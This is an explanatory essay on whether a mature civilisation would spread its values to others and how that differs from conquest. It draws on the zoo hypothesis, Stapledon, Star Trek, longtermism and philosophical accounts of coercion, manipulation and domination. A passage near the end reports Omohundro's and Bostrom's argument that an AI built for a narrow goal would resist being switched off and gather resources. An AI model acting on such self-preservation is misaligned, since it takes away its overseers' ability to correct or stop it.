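# Whether an advanced civilisation would spread its values to others, and how that differs from conquest

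## What does it mean for one civilisation to pass its values to another?

A civilisation passes its values to another when it causes the other to care about the same things or to follow its rules. Human societies have done this to each other with missionaries, schoolbooks, trade law and armies. Writers on extraterrestrial intelligence and the long-term future ask whether something similar would happen between worlds, and in particular whether a civilisation far more capable than ours would try. It might leave others alone, or it might set an example, argue its case, let others use something it has built, or use force.

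Nobody has observed a non-human civilisation, so the evidence on these questions is limited to arguments, models and analogies with human history.

### The terms

"Civilisation" is hard to define. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, avoids the word because humans can hardly define it without describing themselves, and writes of "technologically capable entities" instead. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, points out that biologists work without an exact definition of life, and he settles for a community of intelligent beings who can manipulate matter and energy on a large scale. His definition is adequate here. It includes present-day humanity and would include a population of machines that had outlived its makers. Humans disagree about a lot, and members of other civilisations may too, so "a civilisation's values" has to mean whatever its collective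 decisions in fact serve, which could be the values of a majority or only those of a ruling faction.

A value is something an agent or a society cares about for its own sake and tries to bring about or protect. A civilisation values wilderness, for example, if it leaves a lifeless canyon untouched even though mining it would be profitable and nobody plans to visit. A norm is a standard of behaviour that several agents follow because each expects the others to follow it, such as driving on the left. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that humans have norms at every scale from the social club to the Geneva Conventions, and suggests that there may also be norms among the "cosmic host", his term for the beings whose preferences prevail across the whole of existence. An agent can follow a norm without holding any value behind it. A civilisation might send no probes into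 inhabited systems only because its neighbours send none, and not care about the inhabitants at all.

Value transmission is when one civilisation causes another, by any means, to hold its values or follow its norms. Conquest is taking control of another civilisation or its possessions by force or the threat of force. A conqueror may use that control to change what the conquered believe, or may want only resources such as ore.

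A mature civilisation is one that has reached, or nearly reached, the limits of possible technology, including superintelligent AI and interstellar probes. It could send a single machine to a nearby star, where the machine would build copies of itself from local rock and send them on to other stars. Humanity's Voyager 1, by contrast, would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

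The last two terms describe a civilisation's reach. Its controlled domain is the region where it can reliably enforce outcomes, roughly as a state can within its own territory. Its influenced domain is the region beyond that where it can still affect what others do, as a radio station can affect listeners across a border. Bostrom describes a subtler kind of influence. A civilisation could decide what to do at home partly according to how it thinks outsiders behave, which would give outsiders who care about what happens inside the civilisation a reason to behave as it wishes.

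He also counts some places as outside a powerful party's direct control merely because that party holds back. His example is parents who could legally inject their child with a serum that guarantees the child will choose to take over the family farm. They don't, out of respect for the child's autonomy, but they still hope the child will choose the farm. The definition used here depends on what a party is able to do, so the child is inside the parents' controlled domain because they could change their minds and use the serum.

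### Three kinds of recipient

Most of the literature assumes a recipient that evolved independently on another planet. Sender and recipient would share the laws of physics and probably some history of natural selection, but they might have little else in common. They would also differ enormously in age. The radio astronomer John Ball, in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, estimates that only about one star in ten million is within a thousand years of the Sun's age. He concludes that the usual picture of a technological society meeting an isolated tribe understates the gap, which is more like the one between people and oysters. If so, value transmission may be the wrong idea, since people can farm or protect oysters but cannot persuade them of anything. The comparison is open to doubt, though. Humans, unlike oysters, can follow arguments about values and sometimes change their minds, so a much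 greater mind may still be able to persuade them.

The recipient might instead be a later civilisation on the sender's own world. Crawford says that a planet like Earth could in principle produce technological species several times, perhaps dozens of times, in the billion years or more after complex life appears. In this case the sender is extinct. It may have left records, an altered biosphere or machines that still run, but it cannot answer questions or threaten anyone, except through its machines. Its influence depends almost entirely on what lasts, and Crawford cites work suggesting that even Dyson swarms, vast fleets of structures built around a star to collect its light, may not survive long without maintenance.

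The remaining kind is a civilisation's own distant colonies. Colonists start out with the sender's values, so the sender's problem is to preserve them. Value drift, the gradual and unintended change of values, makes this harder. So does distance, because a colony a thousand light years away waits two thousand years for the answer to a question. At some point the colony has diverged so far that it is another civilisation, but there is no sharp line between the two. Massachusetts was a piece of English Puritan society in 1630, and by 1776 its people were fighting England, but they didn't stop being English in any identifiable year.

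### Fermi's question and the zoo hypothesis

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" The Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already discussed the problem in print, but it was named after Fermi. Ćirković presents it as a conflict between timescales. By the usual estimates, a civilisation that set out to colonise the galaxy would need between one million and a hundred million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older. Some civilisation seems to have had ample time to get here, yet there is no sign that any did. Perhaps civilisations are extremely rare, don't last long, stay at home or hide. Astronomers also haven't looked very hard yet, and Crawford thinks the search is in many respects far from sufficient to show that nobody is there.

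Crawford also considers an optimistic case in which one technological civilisation arises in the galaxy every year and lasts a thousand years. About ten billion would have existed so far, but only about a thousand would be alive now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away. A message between neighbours would then take longer to arrive than either of them lasts. Unless civilisations last much longer than that, most of what they could pass on would reach others only after the senders had died out.

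Ball's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (*Icarus*, 1973) suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Ball predicted that we shall never find them, because they do not want us to and have the technology to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, 2015). In a later essay he lists ten possible answers to Fermi's question, and the zoo hypothesis covers those in which outsiders watch discreetly and do not "dabble". He guesses that only a few of their scientists bother to watch. Other writers have given the zookeepers better motives. Another version of the later essay, *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, cites a 1977 argument by the astronomers Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris that full access to a superior civilisation's knowledge would abort our own development.

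The usual complaint about the zoo hypothesis is that nobody can test it. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) sets aside as untestable any version in which an advanced civilisation deliberately conceals itself. A more damaging objection is that if many civilisations evolved separately, all of them must obey the same rule about Earth, possibly for billions of years. Forgan observes in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that a single defector is enough to end the arrangement. Independent agreement on that scale is hard to believe, so a zoo with many keepers seems to require that values had already been passed on, with one civilisation persuading the rest to keep the rule or forcing them to. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) recounts one such proposal by the radio astronomer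 Ronald Bracewell, who imagined a "pre-emptive civilization", the earliest in the galaxy, which sets the rules for all that come later.

William Newman and Carl Sagan studied Fermi's question mathematically in 1981 and found that the answer depended "powerfully on the politics and ethics of advanced societies", the subject novelists had started with. Ćirković, who quotes them, finds this a deeply unsatisfactory conclusion to so much mathematics.

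### Stapledon, Star Trek and the galactic club

In *Star Maker*, the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon (1937) describes a narrator whose mind travels the galaxy, observing thousands of inhabited worlds. Some highly developed worlds go "mad" and sincerely believe that they must spread their own culture to every star. When such a world meets a sane one, it at first asks only for cultural exchange and perhaps trade. The two come to admire each other, but gradually each finds something rotten in the other's way of life. The sane world leaves it at that, while the mad one decides that its neighbour "must, for its own sake, be changed, or else destroyed", and attacks. In Stapledon's telling, the imperialists begin as missionaries and move from persuasion to war without noticing a change in their motives.

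Other worlds refuse to fight the mad empire, although they could win and know that victory would save many peoples from oppression. They would have to rebuild their whole society for war, and they believe this would destroy the best in them more surely than any enemy could. The empire annihilates three such systems by exploding their suns, and the victims do not resist.

A civilisation that refuses war may still interfere with others. Before the massacres, some of these peaceful worlds had welcomed the invaders and then secretly hypnotised them by telepathy until their collective mind fell apart. The Symbiotics, a still more advanced people, finally bring down the empire by awakening doubts in its individual citizens. The doubts are sound and the Symbiotics mean well, but most of the imperial worlds cannot live by their new insight, and within a few thousand years each has reformed, sunk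 into barbarism or destroyed itself.

The Symbiotics treat younger worlds quite differently. They hide so that the primitives will not "lose their independence of mind", while secretly helping some of them through their worst crises. They preserve peoples incapable of further progress much as humans keep wild animals in national parks, an idea that anticipates Ball's zoo hypothesis by thirty-six years. Later they drop the secrecy and invite every awakened world to help build a galactic community. Some join half-heartedly, and some stay as they are. Stapledon's book is fiction and its plot depends on telepathy, so it is not evidence of what any civilisation would do. It is useful because it distinguishes between open invitation, covert help, covert coercion and holy war, which later writers often conflate.

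*Star Trek* made non-interference famous through its Prime Directive, which forbids Starfleet crews to reveal themselves to less developed peoples or to meddle in their social, cultural or technological development. Most accounts credit the rule to the writer Gene L. Coon, and later commentators have read it as a response to the Vietnam War and to colonialism. It first came up in "The Return of the Archons", broadcast in February 1967, and Captain Kirk broke it in the same episode. The directive protected only "a living, growing culture", and Kirk judged that the planet's culture did not qualify because a computer ruled it. He talked the computer into destroying itself and left a team of sociologists behind to make the society more human. The rule's weakness is that the stronger party decides when it applies. Obeying the rule can also do harm, as a later episode shows when it reveals that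 Starfleet has let sixty peoples die out.

The directive relaxes for worlds that have developed faster-than-light travel. Scientific writing on extraterrestrials has a similar idea in the "galactic club", an imagined association of communicating civilisations, most of them far older than ours. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) explains that, on this view, the members will contact humanity only once it reaches certain technological, intellectual or social milestones. A social milestone is a condition of entry, so a newcomer who wants to join has a reason to adopt the members' norms before anyone has threatened or even addressed it. This works only if the newcomer knows the conditions, and a hidden club does not announce them. Ball thought the whole idea vain, since humans do not admit oysters to their community.

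### Why longtermists took it up

Longtermists hold that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do now. Their interest in the subject starts from the amount of resources in space. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and it is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the galaxy. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If those who hold these resources use them according to their values, those values may determine most of what ever happens.

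That argument depends on how long values and institutions persist. The first allocation matters enormously if early holders can fix their values or institutions for a very long time, a state known as lock-in, but much less if values drift or holders trade and merge. Other expanding civilisations, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "grabby", could also reach many of the stars first. Forethought claims only that the allocation "could" have very long-lasting effects, and presents its practical ideas as untested.

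The rivals the paper considers are human countries, companies and individuals. It warns that a single country or company that seized the unowned resources of the solar system could outgrow and dominate all the others without any military action. One remedy it proposes is a clause in new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. The clause would bind the people who launch the first ships, but it would bind their descendants, a thousand light years away and ten thousand years later, only if it survived as a norm among colonies that no government on Earth could reach in time.

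## What separates spreading values from conquest?

A civilisation might also want strangers to keep a rule about expansion. Suppose a mature civilisation, A, finds a younger one, B, shortly before B learns to build self-replicating probes. A wants B never to release any. A may fear that copying errors will build up over millions of generations until some strain of probe starts consuming inhabited worlds, or it may just like the galaxy as it is. B consists of many rival states and has no settled opinion on the matter.

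A could follow the rule itself, where B can watch. It could argue for the rule, or pay B to follow it. It could run a network for trade and knowledge and admit only civilisations that follow the rule. It could secretly back the factions in B that already dislike probes. It could settle the space around B first, so that B's probes would have nowhere to go. It could threaten B. It could also occupy B, or replace B's people with others who obey.

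Any of these might end with no probes leaving B, so the outcome alone does not show which of them are conquest. It helps more to ask how B got there:

- Can B refuse without ending up worse off than if A had never come?
- Does B change its mind through reasons it can check?
- Can B reverse the choice later?
- Does B still govern itself?

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions separately, under the headings of coercion, manipulation and domination, and the answers sometimes conflict.

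### Threats and offers

Modern discussion of coercion starts with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), whose conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives in simplified form. With A and B in the two roles, A coerces B into keeping its probes at home if:

- A aims to keep B from releasing them;
- A tells B that it will respond to a release in a way that makes releasing them less attractive to B than holding back;
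- B finds this credible;
- B holds back, partly to make that response less likely.

Under Nozick's conditions, A coerces B if A threatens to burn B's shipyards after the first launch and B cancels the launch to save them. If B launches anyway, A has at most attempted coercion. If A shoots down each probe without warning, the conditions don't apply, because B never chose to give in. Occupation falls outside them for the same reason. Some philosophers find this account too narrow. Scott Anderson argues that direct force and threats are often parts of one activity, as when a prison holds inmates with both walls and penalties for escape. Conquest, as defined here, includes both force and threats.

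An offer to send medicine if and only if B holds back has the same logical form as a threat to burn the shipyards if and only if B launches. Hillel Steiner's test (1975), which *Coercive Offers* presents and criticises, tells them apart by comparing how good it is for B to comply once A has made its proposal (*a*), how good it is for B to refuse (*b*), and how good things would have been for B without any proposal (*n*):

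- an offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- a threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- a mixture of the two, or "throffer": *a* > *n* > *b*

Suppose B's future without any proposal is worth 10 to it. The medicine might make complying worth 12 and leave refusing at 10. The threat might make complying worth 7 and refusing worth 1. If A promises the medicine and threatens the shipyards in the same message, complying is worth 12 and refusing is worth 1. *Coercive Offers* objects that an offer nobody wants is still an offer, even though refusing it is better than accepting it. That doesn't affect whether B can safely refuse, which depends only on *b* and *n*.

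The baseline *n* is harder to define. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some job for him. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, yet the slave seems to be acting under a threat. Nozick therefore uses the baseline the victim prefers, and the slave would rather compare his situation with a life without beatings. We also get the right answer for the slave if we ask how B would have fared if A had never come, and we don't first have to settle who has which rights.

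Comparing B's position after refusing with its position if A had never come gives the wrong answer when A has done B a great deal of good. Suppose A cured ten of B's plagues five centuries ago and now says it will bring back three of them if B launches. Even if B refuses to comply, it will be healthier than if A had never come, but A is plainly threatening it. So B's position after refusing also has to be compared with its position if A kept behaving as it had been.

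Payments can become threats once the recipient depends on them. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) describes a donor who has supported a college for years, though he has no duty to, and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman counts this as a coercive threat even if the donor's cause is just. A's payments would put B in the college's position after a few generations, once B's hospitals could not run without A's medicine. B must also be able to refuse the payment. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a reward someone can reject adds an option and leaves the old ones in place, while a reward she can't reject takes an option away, however welcome it is. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he treats a reward of the second kind as equivalent to a penalty.

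### Taking the alternatives away

One party can coerce another without threatening it, by taking away its better options. In Zimmerman's example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job there. Before the kidnapper returns, the owner of the island's other factory finds the worker and makes him the same offer. Zimmerman says that both owners exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

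Settling the space around B resembles the kidnapping. Suppose A fills every planetary system within a hundred light years, then offers B the use of two of them if B keeps the rule. The offer would make B better off than it was the day before, but it is still coercive on Zimmerman's account, because A's settlers prevent B from reaching stars it would otherwise have reached. However, Zimmerman requires that the lost alternative be feasible, so if B could never have crossed interstellar space, A has taken nothing from it.

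Zimmerman suspects that intention matters too. A prosecutor seems to coerce a defendant if he brings a charge he can't prove in order to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain, but not if he brings a heavy charge he thinks he can prove and only later thinks of a bargain. By analogy, if A settled B's neighbourhood for the ore and only afterwards thought of the rule, A would not have coerced B, though B would have lost just as many stars.

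The members-only network is harder to judge. If it offers only things that would not exist without A, an excluded B is no worse off than before. Zimmerman contrasts two traders who sell penicillin. One quietly corners the market and charges an outrageous price, while the other happens to own the last stock after an accident destroys the rest. He is inclined to say that the first coerces his customers and the second only exploits them. A network that absorbed B's old trading partners and forbade them to deal with outsiders would be like the first trader.

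Milder versions of this occur among states. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), an overview of how economic and political liberalism spread across the world, describes what Lloyd Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", in which large countries change the status quo by their own decisions and others have little choice but to follow. Gruber's example is Mexico, which liberalised after a free trade agreement between the United States and Canada. Those two countries could change Mexico's position without threatening it, by trading more freely with each other.

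### Argument, example and manipulation

If A tells B that copying errors make probes dangerous, B can test the claim by building a few probes in a sealed laboratory and counting the errors. But if A says that its science proves the danger and that B wouldn't understand the proof, B has only A's word. Trusting A may be sensible, as it is for patients to trust a doctor, but B hasn't checked the claim. Simmons and colleagues list a monopoly on information or expertise among the means of coercion.

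B can learn from A's example but may draw the wrong conclusion. B sees that A has prospered for a million years without probes, but this is a single, unusually impressive case, and the absence of probes may have had nothing to do with A's success. Simmons and colleagues stress that people can learn from others' experience and still form false beliefs. They cite Chang Kil Lee and David Strang's work on rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Those countries responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that bigger public sectors helped it.

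Secret support for B's factions is different because it may be manipulative. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead perverts the way she reaches decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts theories of manipulation into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure too weak to be coercion. These theories can disagree about whether A is manipulating B. Suppose A secretly funds B's anti-probe party, and every argument the party publishes is true. A may not have tricked anyone, but its funding fits the definition given by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for whom manipulation is hidden influence that its targets aren't aware of and could not easily become aware of.

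The hidden-influence view seems better here. B's citizens could check each claim and still not know which research A had chosen not to fund. They would probably read the same report differently if they knew who had paid for it. So for B to be able to check A's reasons, it must also be able to check where they came from. The hidden-influence view does miss some open manipulation, such as nagging. If A beamed the same plea at B every day for a thousand years, A would be hiding nothing, but B might give in just to make it stop.

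Open support for a faction is easier to defend because voters can discount it. Similar support may be common on Earth. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward, whose work Simmons and colleagues introduce, argue that democracy spreads within regions largely because strong pro-democracy groups in neighbouring countries strengthen would-be democratisers at home.

### Domination, and when a rule is a norm

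Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. A free person can go through any of them, even the ones she doesn't want to use. Pettit thinks open doors are not enough. If a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked, she goes through only because he lets her. Pettit calls this standby control over her choice, and the doorkeeper has it even if he never shuts a door.

Suppose A parks a fleet beside B's star and never mentions it. B's states debate and vote to give up probes. They made the decision, but A could have quickly overruled them. This is domination, in which one party can easily impose its rule on another, whether or not it does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains the standard example, a kindly slave owner who leaves his slaves alone but could stop doing so at any time. Domination is a relationship and conquest is an act, so either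 can occur without the other. A might dominate B for ever without conquering it, or conquer a B that it did not dominate by winning a long, hard war.

Whether B governs itself is a more useful question if self-government is defined narrowly, as B's own institutions deciding what B does. If self-government required the absence of domination, B would lose it on the day the fleet arrived, whatever A did next, and the question would not distinguish arguing with B from occupying it.

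A March 2026 proposal, made in response to Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host, distinguishes norms from domination. Under this proposal, the parties to a norm keep it stable by enforcing it on each other or by showing restraint in return for restraint. A rule counts as domination if it survives only because the stronger side can enforce it with almost no effort. So if B refrains from launching probes only because of the fleet, A and B share no norm against probes. B would launch as soon as the fleet left, whereas a civilisation following a norm would keep holding back for as long as it expected others to.

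A rule backed by force can still be a norm if force isn't the only reason for keeping it. Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can sensibly be the first to keep a bargain without some power that can punish the other side for breaking it, so even good norms may need force behind them. States fine people for driving on the wrong side of the road, but drivers mostly keep to the correct side because everyone else does. Similarly, a rule that civilisation A imposed on civilisation B could become a norm if B later acquired neighbours, or colonies of its own, and relied on them to keep it. A would also have to keep the rule itself. If the rule restricted the release of probes, but A released them whenever it liked and B could do nothing about it, B would just be obeying A.

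### Where the answers disagree

| What A does | Can B refuse at no loss? | Do reasons B can check change its mind? | Can B reverse it later? | Does B govern itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule in view of B | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Argues for the rule | Yes | Yes, if B can follow the argument | Yes | Yes |
| Pays B | Yes, at first | No | Yes, until B depends on the money | Yes |
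| Opens a network to rule-keepers | Only if B keeps its other partners | No | Yes, at the price of leaving | Yes |
| Secretly backs factions | Perhaps, but B doesn't know there is anything to refuse | No | Yes, if B finds out in time | In form |
| Settles the space around B | No | No | No | Yes, at home |
| Threatens B | No | No | Only once the threat lapses | In part |
| Occupies or replaces B | No | No | No | No |

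Only argument passes every test without difficulty, and only if B can follow it. Occupation fails them all. Replacement does too, but differently, since it leaves nobody in B to hold A's values. A has then conquered B without spreading its values there.

Settling the space around B and secretly backing its factions are objectionable for nearly opposite reasons. Settlement leaves B's politics alone, but B can't get the stars back. Secret backing may leave every star within reach, and B can change course once it learns what happened, but its original decision was not quite its own. Which is worse depends on whether one cares more about what B loses or how B decides. Neither is conquest as defined here, because A takes no control of B or of anything B held, though settlement may still harm B if it had planned to use those stars.

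Paying B not to launch probes does it no obvious harm, but gives it no reason to think that probes are wrong. Payment is good enough if A only wants compliance, though A should expect B to launch when the money stops. A threat also gives B a reason it can check, in a sense, since B can count the warships, but the warships have no bearing on whether probes are dangerous. Zimmerman describes the Kantian version of this complaint, that the coercer uses the victim's ability to weigh consequences and ignores her ability to set her own ends.

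Reversibility is also a problem for B. B can keep the rule for a thousand years and then drop it, but once its probes are replicating in other star systems, nobody can recall them. Refusing A and launching may therefore be the one choice B can never undo. This gives A a good argument for asking B to delay, but A asked B never to launch.

The table also wrongly treats B as a single agent. James Vreeland argues, as cited by Simmons and colleagues, that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose conditions on them. B's government might likewise ask A to threaten it so that it could ban probes despite its opponents' objections. A would then be coercing the opponents with the government's help.

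### How policies spread between states

Political scientists use different distinctions. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, while governments sold state companies and opened up to foreign capital. Simmons and colleagues propose four mechanisms by which one country's choices affect another's. In coercion, a powerful country changes what weaker ones stand to gain or lose. In competition, a government copies its rivals for fear of losing investment or exports to them. In learning, a government revises its beliefs based on what happened elsewhere. In emulation, governments copy a policy because their peers have it or because it has come to be seen as what proper states do. Many poor countries, for example, ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights they could not afford to provide.

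If A argues for its values or sets an example, B may learn from it, or may merely emulate a visitor it admires. Competition could also arise within B. If one of B's states joined A's network, its rivals would worry about falling behind and might join without A ever speaking to them. Settling the surrounding space fits none of the four mechanisms, because it works even if B adopts no policy.

This scheme and Nozick's differ over payment. Simmons and colleagues count the manipulation of economic costs and benefits as coercion when the strong do it to the weak, so A's medicine could be coercive even if B were free to decline it. That definition causes few problems in a study of why policies spread, but it is too broad for distinguishing a purchase from a conquest. *Policy Diffusion* separates coercion from the other three mechanisms because the powerful enforce adoption, whereas in the others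 governments respond to one another's decisions. In real cases, it can be hard to tell which mechanism is at work. For example, countries may follow the International Monetary Fund's advice because a loan depends on it or because the ideas have become respectable.

### Does unequal power make every influence coercive?

Joan McGregor objects that asking whether a proposal leaves someone better or worse off ignores how strong each side is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her account, one party has the power to coerce another when the weaker depends on the stronger, for instance because it has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious harm. The stronger party coerces if it takes advantage of this power. A might well have that power as soon as it arrives. Even its polite suggestions could frighten B into obedience, much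 as a driver may not feel free to say no when a policeman asks whether he would mind opening the boot. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about child labour, arguing that if the law lets children agree to work too many hours, someone can always make them do it.

Inequality alone does not make influence coercive. If it did, a mature civilisation could not persuade a young one without coercing it, and sending B a lecture would be as coercive as invading it. McGregor's own account also requires A to take advantage of its position, and Anderson's requires the coercer to create a difference in power or draw on an existing one. A may have the power to destroy B and never use it on the question of probes.

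Philosophers of domination face a related problem, which they call "cheap domination". If people were dominated whenever others *could* gang up on them, everyone would always be dominated, and complaining about it would be pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor, whose students could throw him out if they all agreed to, with a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students would first have to organise, and none expects the others to join in, whereas the diners and staff are already prepared to act together. Similarly, A dominates B much less if it would need centuries of debate and travel before it could attack than if it already had warships in orbit and orders written.

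A can try to reduce B's fear by making its case from far away, helping B build defences, or promising not to punish refusal. B would have trouble verifying that promise. The best evidence would be another young civilisation that had refused A and come to no harm. Without such evidence, B may obey out of a fear that A never meant to cause. Under Nozick's conditions, this would not be coercion, because A communicated no threat, but Pettit would still call B unfree. In either case, B's agreement is weak evidence that the argument convinced it, so A would have reason to ask again when B is stronger.

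### Seeding lifeless worlds

A could avoid all this by working only where nobody lives. It could seed lifeless planets with microbes, or with people or machines it had designed to keep the rule. The region might eventually fill with civilisations that release no probes, without A having defeated anyone.

Whether A passes on its values depends on what it uses as seed. Microbes cannot hold views about probes, and whatever evolves from them over three billion years may inherit only its chemistry from A. A would then have shaped later civilisations without passing on any values. Machines with the rule built in would carry A's values more faithfully than any convert.

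Asking whether such machines could refuse without being worse off than if A had never come makes little sense, because without A they would not exist. Unless their lives are worse than not existing, they can't be worse off, so A could build them as drudges and still pass this test. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is more useful to ask whether A gave the machines reasons to share its values. If A designs minds that are unable to want probes, it has not persuaded them of anything. Writers on free will call such programming "global manipulation" and usually hold that it takes free will away. On Pettit's view, someone who is incapable of taking an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. The machines' contentment would not settle the matter either, since, as Berlin pointed out, a prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison.

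All children get their first values from people they did not choose. Bostrom's farming parents may raise their child among cows and hope for the best without doing anything like injecting the serum. If A explained its rule to its creations and they could later drop it, they would be roughly like human children. If they could not drop it, A would have locked the rule in for as long as they lasted.

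The planets might not have stayed lifeless, either. B might have reached some of them in another few thousand years, in which case seeding them is another way of settling the space around B. Life might have begun on others without help and produced a civilisation with its own values. That civilisation would have lost more than B did, but because it never existed, nobody can ask whether it was free to refuse.

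## Why would an advanced intelligence want other civilisations to share its values?

A civilisation may care what its neighbours value because it fears them, hopes to trade with them, or thinks they would be happier living as it does. A more general argument doesn't depend on fear or kindness, and applies even to neighbours too far away to be a threat.

Suppose civilisation A wants the universe to contain as much music as possible, and civilisation B, some way off, has little interest in music. The argument has five premises:

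1. A cares about music wherever it occurs, and not only at home.
2. B controls a part of the universe that A doesn't.
3. What happens in B's part depends largely on what B values.
4. B would make more music if it shared A's values than it otherwise will.
5. A can get B to share them at a cost smaller than the gain, and has no better way of getting music out of B's part.

If the first four are true, A has a reason to wish that B loved music, but it has a reason to act on that wish only if the fifth is true as well.

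A made-up example shows how much depends on the fifth. Suppose B makes 10 units of music with its resources, and A could make 100 with them. If A converted B, B would make 60, since converts rarely copy their teachers exactly. If conversion used up 5 units' worth of A's resources, A would come out 45 ahead. If A seized B's resources instead, it would gain 90 units, minus what it used up in the war. If the war used up 60 units' worth, A would be only 30 ahead, so it would do better to send teachers. If the war used up 20, A would be 70 ahead, and it would invade if it cared about nothing except music. If B already made 58 units for reasons of its own, conversion would add 2 units and use up 5, so A would do better to leave B alone than to convert it.

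How exacting A's values are also matters. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, has very exacting values. In a written online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he guessed that a spacefaring civilisation from Earth would achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value. He thinks it would use nearly all the energy in the universe, but mostly on copies of ourselves and other familiar things. The philosopher William MacAskill asked whether John would really prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a universe arranged by John to a universe arranged by MacAskill. John called himself a bullet-biter and replied that he might have to value his own judgement "nonillions" of times as much as MacAskill's.

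If A were like John, it would gain almost nothing from converting B imperfectly, and would do better to take B's resources or go without them. If A's values were very easy to satisfy, it would think B was already doing fine. A would gain most from conversion if its values fell between these extremes, so that B served them badly now but would serve them well even if imperfectly converted.

A might also have enough music already. MacAskill describes a future in which a very large and very happy population lives only in the solar system and dies out with the Sun in about five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grew in proportion to size, this future would achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. That conflicts with MacAskill's common-sense intuitions, although he adds that theories on which extra value counts for less and less also have serious problems.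 A civilisation that shared his intuitions could care about the whole universe and still have little reason to interfere with B.

### Agents the argument does not reach

If A only wants music on its own planets, the first premise is false and A has no reason to mind that B has none. A would still want B to be peaceful, but that is a preference about B's behaviour, not its values. Giving B values like its own might even be a mistake. Kant quotes a promise supposedly made by King Francis I of France to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted. Both rulers wanted Milan, so wanting the same thing put them in conflict. Similarly, if A's highest value is that its own people should flourish, a B that copied A would put B's people first and become a rival.

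If A values diversity, the fourth premise fails, because each convert makes the universe less varied. But A would still care what others value. A neighbour determined to make everyone alike would threaten that diversity, so A would want others to tolerate differences, and it might be willing to spread that one value.

If A wants others' choices to be their own, it can accept the first four premises without reaching the conclusion, because most ways of converting B would mean that B hadn't chosen its new values. The serum would have made the child of Bostrom's farming parents a farmer, but the parents wanted their child to choose farming. A can still argue openly for its values and hope that B adopts them.

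The argument can also fail because of what B is like. If B's states compete so fiercely that none can spare resources for music, converting them all to a love of music would change very little. Or B might come to love music without help. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was fairly sceptical that people will converge on the correct moral views and be motivated to act on them, even after very capable AI arrives. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who doubts that there are objective moral truths, expected broad agreement that needless suffering is bad but lasting disagreement about much else, such as whether nature matters for its own sake. They were discussing humans, who share a biology and a planet, so A has less reason to expect B to come to share its values without help.

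### What instrumental convergence predicts

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a machine built only to play chess would be dangerous without careful design. It would resist being switched off and try to acquire more hardware, because staying on and having more hardware would help it win more games. Bostrom developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their reasoning and technology, and gathering resources.

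The list of convergent instrumental goals does not include converting others. An agent has reason to protect its own goals, but other agents' goals matter to it only because they affect what those agents do. To such an agent, B is an obstacle, a supplier or a store of raw materials. If B is weak and has something useful, A may find it easiest to take it, and if B is poor and distant, A will find it easiest to leave B alone. Instrumental convergence gives A a reason to convert B only if B has enough to be worth influencing, B is open to persuasion, and A can't seize or trade for what it wants more easily.

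A has a much stronger reason to want its own colonies to share its values. A wants its future self to keep its goals, because a future self with other goals would work for other things, and the same goes for a colony that acts on A's behalf. John has this worry about himself. When MacAskill asked John whether he feared that his 2026 self would have slightly different values, he said yes, and that the best thing might be to go into cryopreservation immediately and hope to wake up as an upload with his values locked in, though he was not very excited about the idea.

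Bostrom's reasoning applies equally to the recipient. If B is a mature civilisation with settled goals, it will see a persuasive message from A as a threat to those goals. So the civilisations that control the most will be the hardest for A to convert, and young, undecided ones such as ours will be the easiest. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent may gain by changing its goals if others can see those goals and won't deal with it otherwise, so B might adopt A's values to be trusted.

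### Would the urge to expand survive?

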